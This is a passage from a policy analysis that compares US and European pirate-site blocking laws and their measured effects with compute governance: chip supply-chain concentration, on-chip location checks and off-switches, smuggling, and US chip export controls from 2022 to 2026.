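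Even a successful order may not stop the target. DISH won $41.85 million from Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company whose servers carried pirate streams. The company's lawyer complained that the judgment had got it evicted from a Seattle data centre. DISH still counted at least 176 later instances of its programmes on the company's servers in about three months. In November 2026 Virtual Systems opened a new site in Warsaw.

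### What the British blocks did

Blocking a pirate site achieves little if users move to another one. The economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith, Rahul Telang and their co-authors tested whether this happened after three rounds of British court orders. Internet providers blocked one site, The Pirate Bay, in May 2012, another 19 in October and November 2013, and another 53 in November 2014.

The blocks reached nearly every household at once, which made it difficult to find a comparison group. The researchers used browsing records from a panel of people tracked by a research company, and sorted them by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. Because the heaviest users of those sites lost the most and non-users lost nothing, the use of legal services should have risen most among the heaviest users if the blocks changed behaviour.

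The single block of 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. People moved to other pirate sites, to copies of The Pirate Bay or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another computer, often abroad. After the 2013 blocks, users of the blocked sites increased their visits to paid services such as Netflix by about 12 percent on average. In the researchers' first paper on these blocks, the rise was 3.5 percent for the lightest users and 23.6 percent for the heaviest. The 2014 blocks reduced visits to the 53 blocked sites by 90 percent and the affected users' total piracy by 22 percent, with no increase at sites that remained open. They also raised the use of paid services by about 6 percent and viewing on free, advertising-supported services by about 10 percent.

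The last two figures are easy to confuse. *When Tech Giants Cry Wolf*, an article by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, cites an 80 to 90 percent drop in traffic to blocked sites as proof that blocking works. But a site can lose 90 percent of its visitors while most piracy continues elsewhere. If traffic to the 53 blocked sites fell 90 percent and nobody moved to other pirate sites, a 22 percent fall in those users' total piracy implies that the sites had accounted for about 24 percent of it (0.22 ÷ 0.9). Their piracy continued at 78 percent of its earlier level.

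There are also reasons for caution about the gains. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012 and grew quickly, and heavy users of pirate sites might have joined faster than others even without any blocks. The 2012 result counts against this explanation, because the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay showed no such rise after it was blocked. Replications would also be useful because the research came from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that received gifts from the studios' association, though the researchers did publish a result unfavourable to their funder. Dutch researchers similarly found no lasting fall in the share of people downloading from illegal sources after providers in the Netherlands blocked The Pirate Bay.

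Blocking a single pirate site does little, because users can click the next search result. When dozens are blocked at once, users have to try several dead links or learn to use a VPN. Determined users can still do this easily, but for many others it is too much trouble, and a subscription becomes more attractive. Blocks also need constant upkeep. In March 2026 a Paris court ordered four providers to block Movix, a streaming site with more than 387,000 French visitors in a month, along with 21 other sites. According to TorrentFreak, Movix moved to new domain names, and other people set up copies from its published code.

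That upkeep creates pressure to block faster and more broadly, which does more harm to bystanders. Italy's Piracy Shield system requires providers to block a reported address within 30 minutes, and APNIC Blog's *An Italian case study* (2025) describes how it disrupted Google Drive and other lawful services. RIPE Labs, the research site of Europe's internet address registry, explains that many websites can share one numerical address and that hosting companies pass addresses to new customers. Because Italy's blocks last almost indefinitely, an order against a pirate stream can later cut off an unrelated business that has been given the same address.

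The broadest warnings of 2012 were wrong, since the internet has survived website blocking. *A Decade After SOPA/PIPA, It's Time to Revisit Website Blocking* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that dozens of countries had blocked pirate sites while the internet continued to flourish. Temple's *Chicken Little Was Wrong* (2024) compared the critics to the hen who thinks the sky is falling. But the engineers who criticised PIPA had also predicted harm to bystanders and easy evasion, and both have occurred. The amount of harm seems to depend on how a country blocks. British courts considered each application, whereas the Italian system gives providers half an hour to block a site.

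### How blocking returned to Congress

Congress avoided the subject for a decade. In 2022 Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, circulated a draft site-blocking bill to rights holders and internet providers, hoping they would agree on a text before anyone campaigned against it. According to TorrentFreak's *Behind the Curtain*, the two sides proposed amendments that moved them further apart, and the talks failed.

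The next attempt came from Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley and had been one of SOPA's leading opponents in the House. In January 2025 she introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act after more than a year of talks with technology, film and television companies. She said she had fought SOPA to protect the open internet and that the new bill would affect only infringers. Tillis and three other senators proposed a similar measure, the Block BEARD Act, that summer.

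A court case then made legislation more urgent for the copyright industries. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion judgment that record labels had won against the internet provider Cox over its customers' piracy. The justices held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it. This made it harder for rights holders to get providers to cooperate by threatening them with such damages. The House and Senate proposals both dated from 2025, so the ruling can only have sped up a campaign already under way, though PYMNTS, a business news site, called it the catalyst for merging them.

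In May the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, told a Senate subcommittee that the "time is right" for site blocking (Robertson 2026, *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy*). The Capitol Forum's *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking*, which favours blocking, described a House hearing at which nearly every member of the subcommittee on intellectual property supported site blocking.

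The chairman of that subcommittee, the California Republican Darrell Issa, was, like Lofgren, one of SOPA's best-known opponents in the House. He had sponsored the OPEN Act, a rival bill that relied on payment and advertising firms. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to block websites, the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA). Less than two weeks later, on September 24, Lofgren and the Virginia Republican Ben Cline introduced a rival site-blocking bill, the DEFEND IP Act, in the House. Tillis led it in the Senate with Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff.

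### The two bills

Under both bills, a copyright owner first asks a federal court to designate a foreign site as a piracy site, then asks for an order requiring providers to block it. Under the DEFEND IP Act the site's operator has 20 days to respond, but a judge can make the designation without hearing from the operator. Before ordering a block, the judge must consider whether it is technically feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year, and the owner can renew it or ask the court to add the site's new addresses. Owners can also seek orders before a live event such as a football match begins.

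In *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, Van der Sar compared the texts of the two bills, which differ mostly in who must block sites and who pays for mistakes.

| | American Copyright Protection Act | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers covered | Those with at least 100,000 monthly users or subscribers | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers |
| Name servers (DNS resolvers) | Covered above the same threshold | Public ones, if the company earns over $100 million a year |
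| VPNs | Covered above the same threshold | Exempt, if the company provides only VPN or similar services |
| Commercial purpose test for a pirate site | "Only limited" significant purpose besides infringement | "No" significant purpose besides infringement |
| Protection from damages | Broad shield for all providers | Protection for those who comply with an order in good faith |
| Compensation for a wrongly blocked site | Up to $250,000, if the rights holder made the error | None |
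| Rights holder must post a bond | Yes | No |

A site that does not meet the commercial purpose test can still qualify under either bill if its operator designed it mainly for infringement or marketed it for that purpose. So a site with substantial lawful uses is safer under the DEFEND IP Act than under Issa's bill, but not immune.

### Winning over former opponents

The DEFEND IP Act answers several complaints from 2012. It places no duties on search engines, payment firms or advertising networks, so rights holders could not use a private letter to cut off a site's income. A judge must approve every block, and the order cannot prescribe the technique. Engineers had objected that PIPA would force name servers to give false answers, but under the new bill a provider could choose another method. The bill covers only foreign piracy sites, so large platforms that host users' posts would face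 little risk. In *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Zoe Lofgren's office cited these features to distinguish the bill from earlier attempts, which it faulted for lacking due process and threatening free speech.

*ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the 2025 proposals but called them "far narrower in scope" than SOPA and PIPA.

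The negotiations seem to have quietened the big technology companies without winning their support. The backers named in Lofgren's 2025 press release were film, music and authors' groups, unions and ITIF, with no internet company among them. In September 2025 TorrentFreak noted that most large internet services had stayed silent, and suggested that they preferred private diplomacy to a public fight. Google and Cloudflare, which run some of the most widely used public name servers, already carry out blocking orders in other countries, so an American order would be less of a novelty to them. According to EFF, legislators now see technology companies as the establishment, whereas in 2012 the companies still looked like underdogs.

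The large platforms' silence on the DEFEND IP Act matters more than any particular clause in it. The campaign groups of 2012 are active again, but the platforms that could prompt millions of people to call Congress have less to lose. The bill spares most websites, much as the six firms in the worked example could have exempted the platform, though it would still cover the largest companies' name servers.

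### What the opponents still object to

EFF opposes every version of the site-blocking legislation. Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*, argued that the DEFEND IP Act would encourage censorship, the blocking of lawful sites and bad-faith requests. EFF doubts that better drafting can help, for reasons it gave in its earlier criticism of the 2025 proposals. Blocking one shared IP address can take down thousands of unrelated websites. EFF also expected that most cases would go ahead with nobody in court to defend the site, and that once providers had built a blocking system, other people would want to use it.

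The Italian experience supports the first of these objections. The DEFEND IP Act requires judges to weigh the effect on lawful content, which should prevent some errors, but a business harmed by an error would have to go to court to correct it and would receive no compensation. Issa's bill is better on this point, although it would compensate businesses only for the rights holder's mistakes, not for a provider's clumsy blocking.

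Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, focuses on name servers, which companies such as Google run for users all over the world. The group warned that an American order could make a site unreachable everywhere, as Van der Sar reported in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*. Providers might be able to apply the order only to American users, but the bills leave that to them.

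EFF also argues that blocking is pointless because anyone can switch to a VPN or another name server. The British evidence suggests this is too strong, since many users did not bother to switch. But blocking is harder to defend when it harms bystanders and much of the piracy continues anyway, and the 2014 evidence may overstate what blocking would achieve today if more people now know how to use a VPN. The DEFEND IP Act exempts VPNs, which avoids opposition from their users but leaves a well-known way around the block. Issa's bill would close it, and EFF has attacked the bill for this in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026). People also use VPNs lawfully to protect their privacy, so an order against one affects more than pirates.

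### Where the bills stand

Both versions of the DEFEND IP Act were before the Judiciary committees by mid-October 2026, according to *DEFEND IP Act* (2026) from DoRaleigh, a local news site in Tillis' home state. Lofgren had spoken of negotiating a single agreement with Issa and the four senators, according to Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. The two House bills show that they had not reached one. Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election, so other members would have to reintroduce their bills.

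The delay occurred because the sponsors ran short of time while still disagreeing about VPNs and liability, not because of a blackout. They had spent years negotiating to avoid one.

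## How controlling chips differs from blocking websites

Blocking websites reduces piracy mainly by making it inconvenient, as happened in Britain. Advocates of compute governance expect chips to be a better control point, since nobody can copy a chip. The engineering evidence mostly supports them while a model is still in training, but much less once a developer has finished and published it.

### A film and a chip

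Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is a useful target for governance because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Copied films are a good case for testing whether these four properties matter, because we know how attempts to control film copying turned out.

Finding offenders is a larger part of the job when controlling chips than when blocking websites. Websites offering pirated films were easy to find because they needed visitors, and in 2012 rights holders already knew their addresses. A secret data centre needs no visitors, but unlike a film file, it gives outward signs such as its power use. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reported that satellites reliably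 detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones.

Chips differ from online content most in how easily their holders can keep others from using them. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Copying a film leaves the original intact, so once one copy is circulating, the owner can no longer stop people from watching it. However, a customer can rent a chip in another country without possessing it. The cloud company then decides who gets access, much as a card network decides which merchants get paid.

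Because inspectors can measure compute, legislators can set thresholds for it in law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nobody could count pirated copies this way, which is one reason the rights holders' figures for their losses were so easy to attack. But the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also pointed out that European, American and British policies had all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

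The last property is the concentrated supply chain. Very few companies can make an advanced chip, whereas anyone with a computer can copy a film perfectly.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud

Making an AI chip involves several stages that few companies can carry out. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Companies such as Nvidia design the chip, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates it. Other suppliers provide stacks of fast, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the parts. Most of the finished chips go to the data centres of a few very large companies.

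| Stage | Leading firms | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Sole maker |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia has more than 60% of AI computing power |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK hynix 50% and Samsung 33% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No rival at comparable scale |
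| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% of computing power, end of 2025 |

The figure for Nvidia comes from *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), and the one for advanced fabrication from the research group Epoch AI. TSMC's lead is smaller in contract chipmaking as a whole. It had a record 72.5 percent of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reported 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, whose revenue grew by 20 percent in that quarter. These figures include many simpler chips, so they are a poor guide to who can make the most advanced ones.

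The memory market is just as concentrated, but market shares are less stable. Samsung's share rose from 21 to 33 percent in a single quarter while SK hynix's fell from 58 to 50 percent, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). A regulator would still face the same three suppliers, regardless of which one leads.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging may be better targets for regulation than chip fabrication. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced chip fabrication. Limiting fabrication would hurt makers of many other products. The public would have less reason to object to limits on packaging or memory, which would fall almost entirely on AI.

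Users could have evaded PIPA's website blocks by changing one setting. Controls on the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make advanced chips are much harder to evade than any measure in SOPA would have been, because the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Concentration also makes it easier for firms to organise political opposition, because they are few, large and have a great deal at stake. They are spread across several countries, so a government that wants to regulate the whole supply chain needs the others to cooperate. The concentration may also not last. The five largest owners' share rose from 63 to 71 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but Ansari warned that manufacturing capacity was beginning to spread, and China is investing heavily in its own.

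### What the hardware can enforce

An export licence controls a chip only until it is sold. Researchers have proposed ways to keep some control afterwards, including by building controls into the chip. Ansari reviewed the published proposals, sorted them into twenty mechanisms and rated how close each was to being used as of April 2026. Some mechanisms have several versions at different stages of readiness.

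| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records and power to suspend customers; power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs |
| Engineers could build it without new research | Location checks by software; a registry of chips; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Plausible, but no working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches and remote disabling |
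| Idea only | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; chips with built-in limits on connecting to others |

Almost all the measures in the first row are administrative and need no change to the chip. The ratings are Ansari's judgement, based on public literature, and a chip maker may have made more progress in private.

The location check is the most advanced of the controls that use the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, because network congestion also causes delay.

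Ansari cited an estimate that a system of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated the method highly effective and not invasive, but noted that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. They recommended using it as a first check, with inspections when something looks wrong.

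In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia then announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its own tool to verify the identity and location of its chips, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This largely shows that location checks are possible with customers who cooperate, but it is weaker evidence about customers who are trying to deceive the system.

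A treaty that limited training would need more than information about where chips are. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on a chip's operations with licences that chips need to keep working. They conceded that the hardware parts were not ready. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, so they offer weak protection against an owner who wants to alter the counts.

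The most detailed design for an off-switch would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each blocking some essential function until it received a valid, recently signed licence. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would need 400 million transistors, only half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The harder problem is making the circuits resist tampering by someone who has the chip in a laboratory, and nobody has yet built one to test.

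Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Researchers estimate that such controls need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years before enough new chips carry them. On those figures, a programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. The programme depends on manufacturing leverage, which Ansari's pessimistic estimate suggests will also be lost in about 2032. That date is a guess about several trends, but it leaves little room for delay.

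### How the controls could weaken

The most serious limit on chip controls is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same. After two years, it would need about 11,000 chips at the slower rate, close to the smallest cluster that satellites reliably detect, and 28 at the faster rate. With a range this wide, a government cannot tell whether its threshold will last for years or months.

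The falling cost of reproducing older models is a serious problem if the purpose of chip controls is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. It matters less if the purpose is to slow the frontier, because the most capable models will probably still need enormous clusters. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, concluded that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research too. Research results are information, so limiting them would raise the same difficulty that film studios faced.

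Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so that no single cluster stands out. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. The leading open models are roughly a hundred times larger, assuming each parameter takes up one byte in their published files. It is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models, but it has already weakened the case for limiting how chips connect to one another.

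Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 in breach of export controls, though with considerable uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, the industry had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the smuggled chips amounted to roughly half a percent of that total or less.

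If a studio lost control of one in 200 copies of a film, that copy could supply everyone. A smuggled chip supplies only its own computing power. But Barnett puts the size of a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a single buyer who collected that many smuggled chips might have enough for one.

Inspections help, but people can deceive inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they used non-working replicas in place of equipment already shipped to China.

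Companies that rent computing power don't need to smuggle chips. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this leaves out whatever they rented in other countries, which is why the American rule of November 2026 addressed remote access. Renting does involve a cloud company that keeps billing records and can close an account. But a customer turned away by one company can look for another under a different government, the same problem SOPA faced with websites.

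A rule on new chips doesn't cover chips already sold, and a government that expects a treaty may buy extra chips beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

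Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor declared data centres and track new chips from the factory, even if the threshold fell. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail first, because a small facility looks like any other building. The best time to make an inventory of chips is therefore while dangerous training still needs a large site. Sastry and colleagues' case for governing compute was strong in 2024 and is still good for frontier training, but each year algorithmic progress makes more of what governments might fear possible at sites too small for them to detect.

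### Published weights are files

Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Sastry and colleagues compared the finished model with the inputs to training and rated the model low on detectability and quantifiability. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which a gigabit connection could transfer in a little over two hours.

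A frontier model may take 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so Barnett wants governments to act before training and thinks deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. A state that destroyed every copy could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can list everyone who has them.

The spread of Chinese models in 2026 is the clearest example. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and other Chinese developers publish weights that anyone can download. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting such models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The chairs named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and warned that removing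 the models later would take years.

American chip controls might slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they cannot recall one already on a company's servers in California.

To stop people from obtaining published weights, a government would have to go to the websites that host them, the search engines that find them and the internet providers that carry them. That is much of what SOPA would have required, so the engineers' objections of 2011 would apply again. The government would also need a higher success rate than the studios did. A studio gains from every viewer who finds piracy too much trouble and subscribes instead. If the fear is that someone will use a model to build a weapon, discouraging casual users achieves little, because the danger comes from the few who are determined. The House chairs made a more modest recommendation, to keep the models out of federal contract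 work and sensitive infrastructure. That is enforceable because contractors could lose their contracts.

Serving a popular model to thousands of users takes thousands of chips, so a chip rule could limit how widely a company offers a model even after it is published. The rule could not stop a small group from running a copy in private. Openness also has benefits, since companies can adapt a published model and run it without its maker's permission, but that freedom makes the model impossible to withdraw.

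### Doctorow's warning

In December 2011, while Congress was debating SOPA, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave a talk in Berlin called *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that the fight over copying was the first stage of a longer fight over who controls computers.

Doctorow started from the fact that a general-purpose computer can run any program. Nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that a legislator or a film studio dislikes. The nearest substitute is an ordinary computer with software that watches the owner and refuses certain instructions, and that the owner must not be able to find or remove. Doctorow's example was Sony BMG, which in 2005 sold music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers to restrict copying. He added that copy protection is self-defeating, because a customer who can play a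 locked film must already have the key somewhere in the machine.

Doctorow expected groups more powerful than Hollywood to want such restrictions. As computers took over the work of cars, radios and factory tools, other industries and governments would have better reasons to demand them, some involving public safety. He wanted people to keep the ability to see what their own machines were doing and to stop it.

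On-chip controls resemble what Doctorow described quite closely. An off-switch or meter has to work against the wishes of the chip's holder, using a secret inside a device that the holder can take apart. The justification is public safety on a scale that no studio could claim. Governments that import chips would be in the position of the customers he described, depending on equipment that someone in another country could disable. Ansari considered this political objection more serious than the engineering problems of remote disabling.

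Doctorow's technical argument applies less well to chips. Copy protection has to succeed every time because one person who breaks the lock on a film can give it to the world, whereas breaking the lock on a chip frees only that chip. Ansari judged that a government laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Controls might therefore work even if they could be broken, as long as tampering cost more than complying or left marks that an inspector could find. A flaw in the design itself would be an exception, because every chip of that type would have it.

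The controls would also apply mainly to companies with data centres, whereas Doctorow was worried about people's own computers. Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. As long as a government follows that recommendation, Doctorow's warning has limited force.

Better algorithms make it hard to keep controls limited to specialised chips. If a single consumer graphics card could one day train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. A government that still tried would have to supervise ordinary computers, as Doctorow feared. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that this problem already exists, because AI compute is simply distributed computing and governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the whole infrastructure. His argument is overstated as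 long as frontier training still needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Legislators could guard against controls spreading to ordinary computers by naming the kinds of chip the law covers, but this would also make the law easier to render obsolete.

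## Chip export controls as a working coalition, 2022 to 2026

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, without China's agreement. They have no treaty; the United States adopts rules, the other two have followed with their own, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea comply largely because American law reaches them. This is the closest thing to a compute coalition in operation, though it aims to hold back a rival and leaves the members' own AI developers free to train what they like.

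### How American law reaches goods made abroad

TSMC can make a chip in Taiwan and ship it to a customer without its ever touching American soil. The company may still need an American licence, because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American law in steps:

1. American export law covers goods that leave the United States, and it follows them afterwards. A firm in Singapore may need American permission to resell a server to a buyer in Shanghai.
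2. The law also covers software and technical knowledge. Chip designers around the world use American design software, and chip factories use machines built with American know-how.
3. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to things that people make with this software and knowledge. It also covers a product if the factory that made it, or a major machine in that factory, is itself a product of American technology.
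4. The government specifies which products, buyers and destinations the rule covers. For AI chips the main test is performance, and the rule now applies to shipments anywhere in the world.
5. The foreign manufacturer must then apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, as an American exporter would.
6. A company that ships without a licence risks fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Losing the technology is the most serious threat, since a chip factory needs American software, spare parts and repairs.

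American law can also cover a foreign-made machine because of its parts. Normally a machine bound for China falls under American jurisdiction only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, but the government can lower that threshold to zero for particular products.

These rules cover nearly every advanced chip in the world. The foreign direct product rule makes foreign companies themselves answerable to an American agency without a vote in their own parliaments, whereas SOPA would have bound only the American companies that dealt with a foreign site. The United States used the rule against a single firm, Huawei, in 2020, before applying it to China's whole AI industry.

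### The first rules and the allies

In October 2022 the bureau began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the aim as cutting off China's supply of the high-end chips its AI and supercomputing depended on. The rules covered the whole country because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial AI, and controls on military buyers alone would have left most of that access open.

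Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips. The bureau judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and machines. A performance limit gives manufacturers a reason to design products just below it, and this gap stayed open for a year.

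Chipmaking machines were harder to control because several of the leading suppliers are Dutch or Japanese. Another report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in third countries had used the American controls to win new Chinese customers. American toolmakers therefore had a commercial reason to want foreign rivals under the same rules. The report advised the United States to limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join.

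The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls in 2023, with Japan's covering 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch government had criticised the American restrictions, but it limited exports of ASML's advanced machines that year and has tightened the limits several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The United States usually moved first and gave the two allies time to catch up. Its December 2024 update also offered exemptions to countries that had adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

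### A quota for most of the world

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It would have exempted eighteen close partners from caps on how many chips a country could buy, but not Poland or Portugal, both in the EU.

Each capped country could have bought chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its allowance by promising to protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule also placed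 export controls on the weights of some advanced models.

Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, but it did not formally rescind the original until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for those eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

That uncertainty may have let chips through. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, though it was unclear how many. On May 31, 2026, the bureau reminded exporters that a company based in China needs a licence wherever its subsidiary is located, a requirement dating from 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026)).

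The diffusion rule is the coalition's clearest failure. It reached beyond China to dozens of countries that had done nothing wrong. A new administration that disliked the rule stopped enforcing it, without needing a legislature to vote it down.

### Trading controls away

The United States has also suspended controls in bargaining with China. On September 29, 2025, it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Ten days later, China announced worldwide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure. China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security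 (2025) set the American suspension to last until November 9, 2026, unless extended.

China could bargain because it has control points of its own. Pirate sites had nothing comparable to threaten the American government with in 2012.

The switch to case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026 loosened the controls further. The Federal Register notice requires applicants to list remote users based in China and several other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argued that the policy would give China more high-end chips, help it train better models and make enforcement harder. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s. The switch still weakened Washington's case to its allies, because it was asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while offering Nvidia a way to keep them.

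### Rented chips

Chinese companies began renting restricted chips almost as soon as the controls started. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties.

The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 to close this route, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which industry groups and foreign governments have resisted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

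The executive branch then acted without waiting for the Senate. It published a rule on November 19, 2026 that took effect the same day, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual admission for an agency.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. To stop operators from splitting a large customer between sites, the rule counts linked data centres together. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to serve such customers above the limit. Operators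 that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule depends on what the seller knows, so a Chinese company that buys through a local front may avoid it until someone investigates. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, but exempts many purchases there by companies based in the United States. A Malaysian cloud firm therefore faces more paperwork than an American competitor in Malaysia.

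### The MATCH Act

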